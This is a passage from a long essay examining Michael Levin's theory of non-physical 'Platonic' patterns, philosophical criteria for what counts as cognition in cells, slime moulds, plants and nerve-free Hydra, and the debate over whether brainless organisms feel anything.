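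Other scientists have more specific explanations. The physicist and astrobiologist Sara Walker, a former collaborator of Levin's, suggests that unusual conditions reactivate ancient genes, and that new combinations of active genes give cells unfamiliar properties. Antipov (2026) reports this in *Разум существует за пределами материи* ("Mind exists beyond matter"), a Russian summary of the Quanta essay. Coyne also favours the idea that biobots revive behaviour from single-celled ancestors, because biologists can test it. If it is right, the genes that become more active in biobots should tend to be older than the rest, and biologists can estimate a gene's age by looking for its relatives in distant species. Because old genes also do much of the routine work in every cell, researchers would then have to switch off the suspected genes and see whether the behaviour disappeared.

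Coyne suggests that the change in the two-headed flatworms persists because the worms reproduce asexually, which lets changes in their tissue pass to the next generation. This fits the experiments, in which each new worm grew from a piece of an old one. It doesn't explain how the tissue holds the change, but the voltage experiments already point to a possible physical mechanism.

### A map of possibilities

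Levin objects to "emergence" mainly because he thinks it ends inquiry. If the word only means that something surprised people, it doesn't help them find the next surprise. He prefers to assume that the possible patterns form an ordered space, with some closer together than others, so that researchers can explore it systematically.

That is a reasonable research strategy, and chemistry offers a precedent. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to predict an unknown element with an atomic weight of about 68. Four years later chemists found gallium, with an atomic weight just under 70. The table was an ordered space of possibilities, and it worked decades before anyone could explain it by the arrangement of electrons in atoms, which is a physical explanation. An ordered map of what cells can build might be just as useful even if the patterns don't exist anywhere outside the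 cells.

Levin's favourite mathematical examples raise the same issue. In many systems, from heated fluids to electronic circuits, turning up the heat or voltage repeatedly doubles the time the system takes to repeat its behaviour, until it becomes chaotic. Each doubling takes a smaller further increase than the last, by a factor that approaches Feigenbaum's constant, about 4.67. Remarkably, such different systems share a number that no physical law sets. They share it because their responses have the same general mathematical form, but each system has that form because of its own physics.

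### From numbers to minds

Most mathematical Platonists would stop well before the fourth step. Levin asks why everything in the space should be as passive as a fact about triangles. He proposes a spectrum from static truths to active patterns, such as set points, ways of behaving and, at the far end, minds.

Biobots matter most to Levin's claim that some patterns are active, although they are not his only reason for the theory. Prime numbers don't suggest that a pattern can pursue a goal. The evidence he offers for active patterns is the behaviour of organisms with no history of selection, such as biobots, and of simple programs such as the self-sorting lists. If ordinary biology and the programs' rules explain that behaviour, the mathematical examples support only a space of unchanging facts.

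Some things in mathematics seem to move. If "this sentence is false" is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true, so anyone who works through it step by step alternates between the two answers for ever. Closer To Truth lists oscillating logical systems among the ideas that make active patterns easier to imagine. But only the person or computer working through the sentence changes.

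Levin's case for non-physical patterns began with mathematical facts, which nothing physical can alter, but a lesson, a drink or a blow to the head can alter a mind. He could say that the mind stays the same and the damaged body lets less of it through, as a broken radio distorts a broadcast. That may explain injuries, but it doesn't fit learning well, because a person who learns French gains something. He could instead say that a changed body draws on a different pattern, but then the pattern is not the person who learned. Or he could say that minds, unlike primes, respond to physical events, though he would then lose the analogy with mathematics that was meant to make the idea plausible.

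Segall is broadly sympathetic to Levin but disagrees with him on a related point. In *Dialogue with Michael Levin*, he translates the theory into Whitehead's terms and argues that different forms become relevant as the world develops, but the forms themselves would not change. *Platonic Space as Cognitive Construct* (2025) departs further from Levin's view and treats forms as constraints that a naturalistic science can study, without a separate realm.

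### Would any experiment notice the difference?

In his research programme, Levin wants to classify the patterns and work out which physical structures draw on which of them. He also wants to measure how much "free lunch" the space of patterns provides, by comparing the effort that goes into building something with the form and abilities that result. His instruments are biobots and simple programs, which he has compared to periscopes.

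The measurement has the same weakness as the search-efficiency score, because the size of the free lunch depends on what the researcher expected. In the self-sorting lists, for example, the clustering looked like a free lunch until the different speeds of the rules explained it.

The third part could produce testable predictions. Levin's group might predict that a new biobot design will escape from a dead end when standard models of its cells predict that it won't, and then build it. Repeated successes would show that the standard models were missing something. But a physicalist could adopt the same map, make the same predictions and say that the map describes what matter can do. No result that Levin has proposed so far would distinguish his view from physicalism.

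Levin seems content to be judged on usefulness. He told the journalist Elizabeth Weil that "the only thing that ever settles arguments is technology", a line he borrowed from the biophysicist Chris Fields, according to the extract from her New York magazine profile in Rubin (2026), *What Is It Like to Be a Cucumber?*. Technology could settle whether the map works but not where the patterns are, just as successful navigation did not settle whether the stars lie on a sphere.

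### How people have received it

Levin presented the idea to colleagues before the final paper appeared. He and Hananel Hazan organised an online *Symposium on the Platonic Space*, with roughly weekly talks from September 2025. The notes to his opening talk, *Patterns of Form and Behavior Beyond Emergence*, describe the model as speculative.

The published paper drew a harsher response. Levin wrote on X in September 2026 that none of his unpopular positions had drawn so much pushback. He apologised to collaborators "for any shrapnel" and added, "I've placed my bets." Quanta Magazine published Natalie Wolchover's essay on 30 November. Four days later Coyne, an evolutionary biologist who admires Levin's earlier work on left-right asymmetry, attacked the theory. He praised Wolchover for including critics and counted her as one of them.

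Coyne calls the theory untestable and compares it to Intelligent Design, whose advocates treat gaps in biological knowledge as evidence for a designer. He admits that he had not yet read the paper, and some of his criticism misreads it. He writes as if Levin were replacing evolution, when Levin is adding a third source of order to heredity and environment. The comparison with Intelligent Design also fits the mathematical half of the argument poorly, because that half does not rest on a gap in biology. It fits the biobot half much better, because there Levin moves from "selection did not produce this" to "something non-physical did" without ruling out ordinary explanations.

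### The experiments do not depend on it

Levin separates this claim from his work on regeneration. In Thoughtforms Life's *Conversation with David Resnik 1*, a recorded discussion with Resnik, his co-author on two 2026 papers about goals in biology, he says that a "more traditional view" can account for a tissue reducing its error relative to a set point, without Platonic space. He says he goes further because of the biobots, whose set points, if they have any, have no obvious evolutionary origin.

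A biologist can therefore accept that voltage helps to decide whether a flatworm grows a second head, and even that the tissue has a goal in TAME's sense, while rejecting Platonic space entirely. Walker likewise disputes only the explanation of the xenobot experiments, not the experiments themselves. If someone showed that tissue stores a rewritable target shape, it would be a major result for Levin's framework, but it would not be evidence that the shape came from outside the physical world.

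## What counts as cognition or intelligence

Someone could accept every experiment on *Stentor*, *Physarum* and flatworms, reject Levin's non-physical patterns, and still not know whether what these organisms do counts as cognition. Cognitive scientists share a list of topics, including perception, learning, memory and decision-making, but *Rethinking the Problem of Cognition* points out that they do not agree on what cognition is.

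The argument for cognition without neurons runs as follows:

1. An ability is cognitive because of what it does, whatever it is made of.
2. Some systems without neurons do the same things.
3. Those systems therefore have cognitive abilities.

The first premise is attractive because people already attribute memory to animals with very different nervous systems. An octopus has most of its neurons in its arms, and nobody concludes that it cannot learn. But it is hard to say what memory or learning does. If memory is any effect of the past on later behaviour, then a sheet of paper that folds easily along an old crease has memory. The second premise is then trivially true, but hardly anyone would accept the first. The first is easy to accept if memory means recalling something like last summer's holiday, but then no cell satisfies the second. The argument needs one description of cognition under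 which both premises hold.

Philosophers call a criterion that separates cognitive processes from all others a "mark of the cognitive". They have proposed several, and whether a thermostat, *E. coli*, *Physarum* or a flatworm counts as cognitive depends on which one is used.

### Acting for reasons

In *The Mark of the Cognitive*, Adams and Garrison (2013) propose that only systems able to act for reasons of their own are cognitive. Such a system does one thing in order to achieve another, and it contains representations of both the goal and the way to reach it. The reasons need not be conscious and may have come from evolution.

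A representation, unlike a mere effect, can be wrong. If someone holds a match under a thermostat's sensor, the heating may shut off in a cold room. The thermostat seems to be wrong about the room, but its sensor responds to the air touching it, which is warm. Adams and Garrison raise the same problem for sensory neurons. A signal with several possible causes may be a false sign of its usual cause, or a true sign that one of those causes is present. In the second case, they hold, the neuron only passes on information. Adams and the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa also require that a cognitive state not get its meaning from anyone else's, as a passage quoted in Inference's *Shining a light on cognition* explains. The numbers on a thermostat's dial, by contrast, stand for degrees only because engineers calibrated it.

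That last objection doesn't apply to *E. coli*, since no engineer gave its methyl groups their role. But it swims towards some chemicals that it can hardly use as food. Its signal could be wrongly indicating food or correctly indicating the chemical. Nothing in the cell determines which, because no part of the circuit checks whether the chemical was nourishing, whereas a person who bites into a wax apple discovers that it isn't food.

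*Physarum* is a better candidate for making mistakes. It slowed when another cold spell was due, even though the air was still warm, so the slowing could not have been a true sign of cold. Adams and Garrison suggest that well-understood oscillators could produce a rhythm that mimics memory, and the discoverers explained the behaviour the same way. To show that the cell had made an error and had not just continued to oscillate, researchers would have to find that false alarms change its later behaviour, for instance by making it stop slowing sooner than it would if its oscillators simply drifted out of step.

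A flatworm crawling towards liver might act for a reason, but the experiments do not show whether it represents the food or merely reacts to a familiar floor. The voltage that leads a regrowing trunk to form a second head is more like an instruction than a description of the present body, and an instruction can go unfulfilled but cannot be false. Adams and Garrison allow represented goals as well as beliefs, so if tissue stores a target shape and corrects departures from it, as Levin thinks, it would meet part of their criterion. It would still need to represent how to reach that shape.

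Adams and Garrison argue that bacteria lack cognition because the chemistry in a bacterium does not amount to a reason. They do not object to chemical explanation as such, since reasons have a chemical make-up too. Elpidorou, in *Reasoning about the Mark of the Cognitive*, objects that this begs the question, because the lack of reasons shows that bacteria are not cognitive only to someone who already accepts that cognition requires reasons. Adams and Garrison could instead start from the intuition that bacteria are not cognitive and offer their criterion as the explanation, but their opponents do not share that intuition.

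Elpidorou also thinks the criterion excludes too much. He cites a patient known as DF, who lost much of her ability to recognise shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning. She could not tell the angle of a slot, yet she could post a card through it without difficulty. She had no accurate belief about the angle that could have guided her hand. Elpidorou still thinks her action was cognitive, since she could choose whether to do it and could learn from her mistakes. A defender might reply that DF had a good reason to post the card, because someone had asked her to, and that only the turn of her wrist lacked one. That reply saves the criterion, but it excludes much of what vision scientists study from cognition.

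The criterion captures an important difference. A system that can discover that one of its beliefs is false and revise it can do things that no bacterium can. It is less obvious that every system without this ability is equivalent to a thermostat.

### Sensing and moving

Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken (2006), in *Principles of minimal cognition*, set a much lower threshold for cognition. They hold that it begins with sensorimotor coordination, in which what an organism senses guides how it moves, and its movement changes what it senses next. They also require the organism to have a body that produces and maintains itself.

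Van Duijn and colleagues count it as cognition when *E. coli* swims up a chemical gradient, but not when it switches on its genes for digesting lactose. Both are useful responses to the cell's surroundings, but the lactose response changes which reactions make up the cell's metabolism, whereas swimming changes where the cell is, and so which chemicals its metabolism has to work with.

Van Duijn and colleagues defend this line against the philosopher Alvaro Moreno and his collaborators, who argued that cognition requires a nervous system. On Moreno's view, a bacterium's swimming only extends its metabolism, while neurons carry fast signals that are insulated from slower metabolic processes. Van Duijn and colleagues answer that the chemotaxis circuit is already insulated in this way. Its signalling branch works in milliseconds and has its own organisation, although metabolism supplies its energy.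 The chemicals that *E. coli* pursues but cannot use support this answer, since a response that merely extended digestion should not occur to them.

A thermostat does not meet this definition of cognition, because it neither moves about nor maintains itself. *Physarum* does meet it, and Reid and colleagues suggested that its pulsing walls may be a counterpart of a nervous system, because they carry information through the cell and feed back on one another. A crawling flatworm also meets the definition, but its regrowing trunk does not, because regrowth changes the body but not its position.

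Levin would say the trunk does move, through the space of possible body shapes. But by the same reasoning, the lactose response is a movement through the space of possible metabolisms, so the distinction van Duijn and colleagues wanted disappears. Someone who accepts their criterion can't count the flatworm experiments that matter most to Levin as evidence of cognition.

The line is also awkward for bacteria. *E. coli* guides its swimming by comparing present conditions with those a few seconds earlier, but it can keep its lactose genes running after the sugar has gone and pass the proteins on for several generations. If keeping and using information about the past matters to cognition, it is odd to count the shorter memory and exclude the longer one.

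Other philosophers think that even sensing is unnecessary for cognition. Miłkowski (2017), in *Is Empiricism Empirically False?*, imagines an early animal that has no sense organs but whose cells coordinate their own contractions. He counts it as minimally cognitive if it actively preserves its internal organisation through neural activity or something equivalent. He also notes that many theorists deny that animals have representations if they can only move towards or away from a stimulus, so some people who do not accept Adams's criterion agree with him on that point.

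### Staying alive

In *The biogenic approach to cognition* (2006), Pamela Lyon calls the usual method of studying cognition anthropogenic, because it takes human cognition as the model and works down. Her biogenic alternative begins with the conditions of life and asks why organisms would need cognition at all. In *The Human Stain*, Lyon and Keijzer compare the usual method to the dyes that biologists put on a sample. A dye brings out certain structures sharply, and the observer may then assume that those are the structures that matter.

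Lyon's proposal is a method rather than a definition, but it fits definitions that tie cognition to survival. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* quotes one from Bourgine and Stewart, under which a system is cognitive if and only if its sensory inputs trigger actions in a way that satisfies a "viability constraint", roughly a condition for continuing to exist. A thermostat fails this test because its existence does not depend on the temperature it controls, but a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low seems to pass.

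*Grounding cognition* (2021), by Bechtel and Bich, offers a reason to treat the bacterium differently from the vacuum cleaner. It distinguishes the parts of a cell that do work, such as the flagella, from the control mechanisms that regulate them. In *E. coli*, the control mechanism responds to food gradients, the cell's energy supply and the presence of other bacteria. By steering well, it helps create conditions in which the cell can build more receptors and flagella. The vacuum cleaner's control system recharges the battery but does not build or repair the vacuum cleaner.

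*De-anthropomorphizing the mind* (2026) applies this approach as broadly as possible. It defines as cognitive every organism that acquires, stores and uses information to regulate its behaviour and its dealings with the environment, which includes all life. It classes non-living materials that adapt to their surroundings only as "proto-cognition", because they do not maintain themselves.

If cognition is defined broadly enough to include all living things, the word no longer distinguishes one organism from another. Van Duijn and colleagues quote the remark that "Seeing cognition everywhere is virtually equivalent to seeing it nowhere in particular", and add that a theory of cognition ought to separate the rabbit from the carrot. A defender of the broad definition can say that the rabbit has far more cognition, but must still explain the difference.

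*Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* raises the less obvious objection that if mind simply is life, artificial cognitive systems are impossible by definition, although building them has always been one of the aims of cognitive science. The objection applies equally to van Duijn and colleagues' requirement of a self-producing body. Whether a machine could think should depend at least partly on what it can do.

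The table sets out the verdicts, with the low definition from the first section in the last row.

| Criterion | Thermostat | *E. coli* swimming | *Physarum* avoiding its slime | Flatworm crawling | Flatworm trunk regrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts for its own reasons | No | No | No | Unclear | Only if it represents a target and how to reach it |
| Senses and moves in a self-producing body | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
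| Uses information to stay alive | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps and uses information to select actions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, between a head and a tail |

The low definition excludes a simple thermostat only because a thermostat keeps no record, and it still includes a car's cruise control. This is a real drawback, but the definition is worth accepting because experimenters can look for what it describes without first deciding what is alive or what has beliefs.

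### Is it the same learning?

The second premise depends on evidence that systems without neurons do what animals do. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims trace the main doubts about this evidence to Loy and colleagues (2021) and the philosopher Carrie Figdor. Loy and colleagues see no irrefutable evidence that learning without neurons resembles what cognitive scientists study. Figdor points out that a mathematical model shared by a bacterium's behaviour and a mammal's leaves out how the two are related.

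Figdor's point is hard to dispute, since the equation for integral feedback also fits cruise control. It limits what we can conclude from a model, but it doesn't count against experiments on the organisms themselves. Loy's objection is stronger for some abilities than for others. Few findings about animals are "irrefutable", but by ordinary standards the evidence for habituation in *Stentor* is good, while the evidence for conditioning in single cells is much weaker. The sceptics are therefore right to refuse a general verdict on "non-neural learning", but the same reasoning counts against dismissing all of it.

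Reid also defends the second premise by arguing that all organisms live in a changing and dangerous world, and so can benefit from detecting, storing and learning from information. He finds it strange to reserve the word "cognition" for the minority with neurons. But a shared problem does not guarantee a shared kind of solution, since camels and cacti both have to survive drought but only camels walk to water.

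Adams presses the sceptical case further in *Cognition wars* (2018). He compares plants that fold their leaves in the cold to a garage door that stops when its sensor detects something in the way, and argues that both respond to information without thinking. He accepts cognitive words for plants and bacteria as metaphors, but objects when biologists mean them literally.

Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?*, reply with the example of *Lavatera cretica*, a plant in the mallow family. Its leaves turn during the night to face the coming sunrise, and they keep doing so for several days when they can no longer track the sun. Adams does not count this as cognitive anticipation, which he thinks involves representing the future. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo answer that he has confused what needs explaining, that the plant prepares for sunrise, with one explanation of it, that the plant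 uses representations.

They are right to separate the questions, but doing so doesn't prove their case. A clock set to yesterday's sunrise would also turn the leaves in time, much as the rhythms in *Physarum* may explain its slowing. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo concede something similar about roots. In seedlings of the small plant *Arabidopsis*, roots grew down towards a salty layer and bent upwards before touching it. The roots may have weighed salt against gravity, or a strong enough salt signal may have overridden the response to gravity. To find out, researchers would need to vary several cues together and test whether the response to one depends on the others in a way that no simple ranking of the cues could produce.

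### Starting from abilities instead of a definition

Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims compare the search for a mark of the cognitive to the Hydra of Greek myth, since every answer produces more questions and criteria. They recommend treating definitions as working tools that researchers revise as they learn more. They also think nobody should assume in advance that only animals with neurons have cognition, or that all living things do.

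Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims take the study of how development evolved as their precedent. Biologists have never agreed on what counts as development. Many restrict it to the growth of animals, plants, fungi and some algae into adult forms, while others include the changes that a single cell goes through in its lifetime. They have discovered a great deal despite the disagreement. In 1963 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr called the search for shared genes in distantly related animals "quite futile". Two decades later, biologists found that flies and many other animals use related genes, called *Hox* genes, to lay out the body from head to tail. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims expect research on cells and slime moulds to follow the same course and become a normal part of comparative biology, without overturning cognitive science as some supporters of the research hope.

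Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, thinks that treating plants as cognitive may be valuable more for guiding research into concrete abilities than for settling whether they are true cognisers. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, avoids the disputed word for early animals and writes of "coordination", meaning the way a system regulates its parts in response to internal and external signals.

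One objection to studying cognition without defining it is that researchers still have to choose which abilities to look for. Researchers in basal cognition look for memory and decision-making in bacteria, but not digestion, because psychologists already study memory and decision-making. The list therefore carries over an idea of cognition from the human case, which Lyon wanted to avoid. This does little harm as long as researchers define each ability precisely. An experimenter can test whether a response recovers, or whether it depends on pairing stimuli, without knowing whether the result is cognition. But such results alone, however many there are, can't settle whether it is.

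Solé and colleagues try to avoid the question of what counts as cognition. They place cells, slime moulds, organs and biobots on a map whose axes are spatial complexity, computational complexity and the role of development, and look for clusters and gaps. The positions are relative rather than measured, so for now the map organises what biologists already believe about these systems.

### Shared ancestry or mere resemblance

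If bacteria, slime moulds and animals all remember, they may have inherited the ability from a common ancestor, which biologists call homology, or it may have evolved separately in each line. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims warn that similarity alone is not enough to tell which happened. People who hold that all living things share the same cognitive abilities tend to assume inheritance, since the abilities would then go back to the last common ancestor of all life. On this view, cognition began with life, and later evolution only elaborated on it.

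Two organisms can share molecular parts without having inherited the abilities that use them from a common ancestor. Octopuses and vertebrates both have single-lens eyes that detect light with related proteins, but the two kinds of eye evolved separately. Similarly, bacterial films signal through potassium channels, as neurons do, and researchers have linked the signals to memory in both cases, but the channels may be related even if the memories are not. The arrangement of related parts can also change. *E. coli* and *Bacillus subtilis* steer with related proteins wired in opposite directions.

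To find out whether habituation in *Stentor* and in animals has a common origin, biologists would have to test many species on the branches between them, including the choanoflagellates, the closest single-celled relatives of animals. If most of these species habituated using the same molecules, inheritance from a common ancestor would be the better explanation. If only scattered species habituated, each by a different mechanism, the ability probably evolved more than once. Species that don't habituate would be harder to interpret, because a lineage can lose an ability. So far biologists have tested only a few species, mostly those that are easy to keep in a laboratory.

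*Stentor*'s habituation could still be learning even if it evolved separately from human learning, just as bats and birds both fly although they evolved flight separately. But a separate origin would make it less likely that studying single cells will reveal how human memory began.

### What neurons add

Researchers can compare the body of *Hydra* with and without its nervous system. *Hydra* is a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, a tube with a mouth and tentacles at one end and a sticky foot at the other. It has no brain, only a net of neurons spread through its body. *On being a Hydra with, and without, a nervous system* (Hanson, 2023) reviews experiments, most of them from the 1970s and 1980s, in which biologists removed the net. They used the drug colchicine or other means to kill the stem cells that produce neurons, and the existing neurons disappeared over several weeks. The two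 layers of muscular skin that make up the rest of the animal survived.

| | Normal *Hydra* | Nerve-free *Hydra* |
|---|---|---|
| Response to bright light, food extract or a gentle touch | Yes | None |
| Response to a hard pinch or electric shock | Contracts | Contracts |
| Spontaneous electrical pulses | One every few minutes | None in ten hours |
| Speed of electrical signals along the body | 5.7 cm per second | 1.8 cm per second |
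| Feeding | Catches and swallows prey | Has to be fed by hand |
| Regrowing a head | Yes | Yes, about a day later and less regularly |

The nerve-free animals mostly lie on their sides, though they still occasionally bend their tentacles and expel fluid. Biologists have kept them alive for more than two years by pushing shrimp into them and squeezing out the remains. When researchers grafted the stem cells back in, the animals recovered their normal shape and growth.

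*Hydra* tissue without neurons can carry a signal the length of the body and rebuild a head. This is better evidence for Levin's view that regeneration does not need a nervous system than his planarian work, because a planarian trunk keeps its nerve cords. Without neurons, however, *Hydra* loses most of its responsiveness to its surroundings and nearly all its spontaneous behaviour.

Not all of what a nerve-free *Hydra* loses is due to the missing neurons. The stem cells that make neurons also make gland cells and stinging cells, which detect prey as well as sting it. A nerve-free *Hydra* also does not show what animals were like before neurons evolved. Once the neurons are gone, its skin cells make several genes normally associated with neurons more active, so they may be compensating in ways that an ancestor's cells did not.

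The comparison is still relevant to what nervous systems first did. Miłkowski describes a proposal by Keijzer and colleagues that early nerve nets coordinated sheets of contracting muscle, and only later linked senses to actions. Nerve-free *Hydra* are nearly paralysed, which fits this proposal, but they have also lost their senses, which fits the traditional account equally well. Nejad Kourki suggests that coordination evolved in stages, from unspecialised cells signalling to one another, to neurons specialised for coordination, to organised nervous tissue. Nerve-free *Hydra* resemble the first stage because their skin cells pass signals directly through gap junctions.

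When Hanson wrote, nobody had published the most relevant experiment for the second premise, a test of learning in nerve-free *Hydra*. Normal *Hydra* habituate. They stop contracting after repeated jolts but still contract at a flash of light, so they are not simply tired. Nerve-free *Hydra* still contract when shocked, so researchers could give them repeated weak shocks, check that a pinch still made them contract, let them rest and then repeat the series. If they habituated as normal *Hydra* do, neurons would be unnecessary for this kind of learning even in an animal that has them. If they did not, researchers would have to rule out damage and poor health before attributing the difference to the missing neurons.

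### How well a problem gets solved, and by what

Disputes about cognition often get mixed up with disputes about intelligence. Levin uses "intelligence" to mean how well a system reaches its goals when conditions change, whereas cognition depends on the kind of process involved. A person can be thinking while taking every wrong turning in a hedge maze, and a river can reach the sea by an efficient route without thinking.

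A population of bacteria can meet William James's test of intelligence, reaching the same result by different means, even though no bacterium stores information about the drug it faces or selects a response to it. Some bacteria may survive an antibiotic because a mutation lets them pump the drug out, and others because a mutation alters the molecule the drug attacks, while the rest die.

A high score on Levin's measure of search efficiency is not evidence of cognition, because the measure rates the solution and doesn't show how the system found it. The plasmodium's efficient networks are not evidence of cognition either, but its use of its slime trail is, because the trail records where it has been.

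In practice, a system's behaviour can be evidence of how it works internally. A system with only one fixed response will usually fail when conditions change, so repeated success in new conditions is a reason to look for stored information and a way of choosing between actions, though researchers still have to find them.

### Which disputes are about words

The dispute over whether *E. coli* is cognitive is about words, because the two sides would still disagree after accepting all the same experimental results. Adams and van Duijn can agree about every enzyme in the circuit. The dispute over *Physarum* in the maze is similar. Solé and colleagues, who include Levin, write that *Physarum* does not compute its path in any representational sense. Adams would agree, and differs from them only on whether cognition requires representation.

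The right experiments would settle other disputes, such as whether amoebae form associations or merely reverse their response to an electric field, whether flatworm tissue corrects its shape towards a stored target, and whether *Stentor* and animals inherited habituation from the same ancestor. Adams's criterion also raises factual questions, since a cell that detected and corrected its own false alarms would count against his view.

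The choice of word still matters. Readers who learn that a cell "decides" may assume that it considered the alternatives, and some will also assume that it feels something, which is a separate question. A word can also suggest useful experiments. Researchers tested *Stentor* for faster relearning because animals that habituate show it, and they found it. Saying that a rolling stone has a goal has not yet led to any new findings about stones.

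## Whether brainless organisms feel anything, and whether it matters morally

Nothing that an organism does proves that it feels. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, point out that a tap below the knee can still make the leg kick after an injury has cut through someone's spinal cord, but the patient doesn't feel it. Learning is not proof either. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of an earlier book by the same two biologists, cites experiments in which people learned to fear stimuli that they had not consciously perceived. Learning about a stimulus therefore doesn't require experiencing it, although these people were awake and having other experiences, so the experiments don't show that a creature with no experience at all could learn. Even if amoebae really form associations, we wouldn't know whether they feel anything.

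Rouleau and Levin (2023), in *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, acknowledge that nobody can measure sentience directly, even in other people, and that a system could in principle behave like a sentient one without being sentient. The dispute is therefore about which observable facts, if any, make feeling likely in something that can't report it.

### The case for feeling in every cell

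The psychologist Arthur Reber, the plant biologist František Baluška and their collaborators hold that all living things feel and that nothing else does. Reber, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The CBC theory and its entailments*, call this the Cellular Basis of Consciousness. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Bacteria learn, remember, navigate and make decisions.
2. Unfeeling mechanisms could not have produced so many abilities, so the first cells felt.
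3. Evolution keeps what works, so all the descendants of those cells feel too.
4. Anyone who thinks feeling began later has to explain how it arose in the offspring of creatures without it.

The first step is partly true. Bacteria do navigate with a short memory, but they inherit the link between warmth and low oxygen rather than learn it. Reber and colleagues also use "cognition", "sentience" and "consciousness" as loose synonyms, so they treat any evidence of cognition as evidence of feeling. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024) reply in *Cell consciousness* that something can process information without experiencing anything. They argue that a few reactions and a fairly simple set of equations fully explain how a bacterium steers. One of them, Victor Sourjik, helped to measure how strongly bacterial receptors amplify a signal.

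In defence of the second step, Reber and colleagues say it is improbable that each ability evolved separately, as it would otherwise have had to. But evolution has produced many separate abilities in bacteria, including several ways of digesting sugar, and nobody thinks feeling is needed to explain these. Even a sentient *E. coli* would still need its receptors and enzymes. *Debunking a myth*, an earlier critique, adds that the theory's supporters treat cells as either robots or conscious agents and overlook how flexible ordinary cell chemistry is. Habituation in *Stentor* is an example of this flexibility, because changes in the cell's touch sensors seem to explain most of it.

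The fourth step, which Reber and colleagues call the "emergentist's dilemma", is the most serious. If birds were the first animals to feel, for example, something remarkable must have happened between them and their unfeeling ancestors, and the researchers say nobody has explained what.

Proponents of cellular consciousness admit that they still have to explain how feeling began at the origin of life. Baluška, Miller and Reber (2021), in *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*, look for the answer in the cell's excitable membrane and internal skeleton, but identifying these structures doesn't explain why their activity should feel like anything. Biologists have to explain the origin of life anyway, but an account of how chemicals began to maintain and copy themselves wouldn't explain why this felt like something. Dating life and feeling to the same time therefore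 doesn't reduce two mysteries to one, as a defender might claim.

The dilemma is also a problem for Reber and colleagues' own view. If unfeeling ancestors of birds couldn't have had offspring that felt, it is hard to see how unfeeling chemicals could have formed a cell that did. Anyone who accepts the argument should probably accept panpsychism, the view that feeling is present throughout nature. Reber and colleagues reject panpsychism, and criticise a rival theory for implying that a shaken beaker of sand might be conscious.

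### What anaesthetics do to a slime mould

Reber and colleagues also ask why plants would respond to anaesthetics if they felt no pain. Robinson and colleagues answer that these drugs act on ion channels and on microtubules, the protein tubes that help give a cell its shape, and plant cells have both. Plants make morphine, cocaine and nicotine as defences against animals that eat them. They store these compounds in sealed compartments and release them when an animal breaks the cells open, which is too late to relieve any pain in those cells.

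Anaesthetics can affect cells without affecting consciousness. Lidocaine numbs a dental patient's jaw while the patient stays awake, and similar drugs stop the ciliate *Tetrahymena* from moving.

Kippenberger and colleagues tested the anaesthetic propofol on *Physarum* by soaking the oat flakes in it for another 50 runs of their five-fork maze. At the second, third and fourth forks, the cells turned towards the food less often than they had with plain flakes. The largest drop was at the third, from 79 to 54 per cent. The researchers wrote of "propofol-induced amnesia".

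A simpler explanation is that propofol repels the cells. When the team put a drop of propofol on one branch of a single fork and a drop of its solvent on the other, with no food on either, 75 per cent went to the solvent. A cell that avoids propofol will tend to avoid flakes soaked in it, however good its memory. Even undrugged cells had shown no preference at the one fork without food, so there was no memory for the drug to remove. Kippenberger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell an effect on memory from a repellent effect.

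To test whether propofol impairs memory or only repels the cells, researchers could train every cell on plain flakes, expose some to propofol and others to an equally repellent dose of quinine, rinse them all, and then test them at a fork without food. If only the propofol group forgot, the drug would have impaired memory. That would still not show that the cells had been conscious, because a drug can impair memory without removing consciousness. Some sedatives leave patients awake and talking but unable to remember it afterwards.

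Evidence from anaesthetics doesn't count against the view that being alive is enough for a cell to feel. Ether stops a whole plant responding while its cells stay alive, but *A litmus test for plant consciousness* points out that researchers can anaesthetise single cells too, so someone who holds this view can say that the plant's cells lost consciousness without dying.

### How much nervous system?

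Robinson and colleagues think that consciousness requires a nervous system and a brain of at least a certain complexity, and that it probably arose about 500 million years ago. They think all vertebrates, arthropods (the group that includes insects and crabs), octopuses and squid are conscious. Their main evidence comes from people. Damage to certain brain regions can abolish consciousness, and electrical stimulation of those regions can produce sensations. This shows what human experience depends on, but it can't show that a cell feels nothing. It is still reasonable to start from people, because only humans can report what they feel.

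They also make a weaker argument, that the brain could not do so much unconsciously if every nerve cell were conscious. But a nerve cell might feel something that the person does not. Levin similarly says that people don't feel their liver being conscious, but they don't feel one another being conscious either.

In *Neurobiological emergentism*, Feinberg (2025) answers the emergentist's dilemma by proposing three stages in the emergence of feeling. Single cells sense but do not feel. Animals with simple nervous systems, such as nematode worms and sea slugs, are "presentient". Feeling appears in animals with more than roughly 100,000 neurons, many specialised neuron types, and several levels of processing that influence one another. Such brains also contain maps, such as an ordered copy of the image on the retina. Feinberg compares feeling to breathing, which lungs can do although no single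 lung cell can.

The comparison shows that a whole can have a property that its parts lack, so feeling could have started late without a miracle. But anyone who understands the lung's air sacs can see why lungs exchange gases, whereas nobody who understands a brain's wiring can yet see why it should feel like something. Feinberg replies that describing a brain will always differ from being one. That may explain why no one can feel another animal's pain, but it doesn't explain why 100,000 neurons should be enough for feeling when 20,000 are not. Neither side has explained how feeling arises, so the dilemma is a poor reason to think that feeling began with cells rather than brains.

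### Open-ended learning as a marker

Ginsburg and Jablonka avoid the question of mechanism by looking for an ability that only a feeling organism is likely to have evolved. Their 2020 paper with the philosopher Jonathan Birch, *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, starts with features that most researchers would accept as jointly enough for experience, including combining information from several senses, attending to some things and not others, and distinguishing oneself from the world. It then argues that one kind of learning needs all of them. For instance, an animal that learns to avoid a black-and-yellow buzzing object with a particular smell has to bind the colours, sound and smell together and pick the object out from its background.

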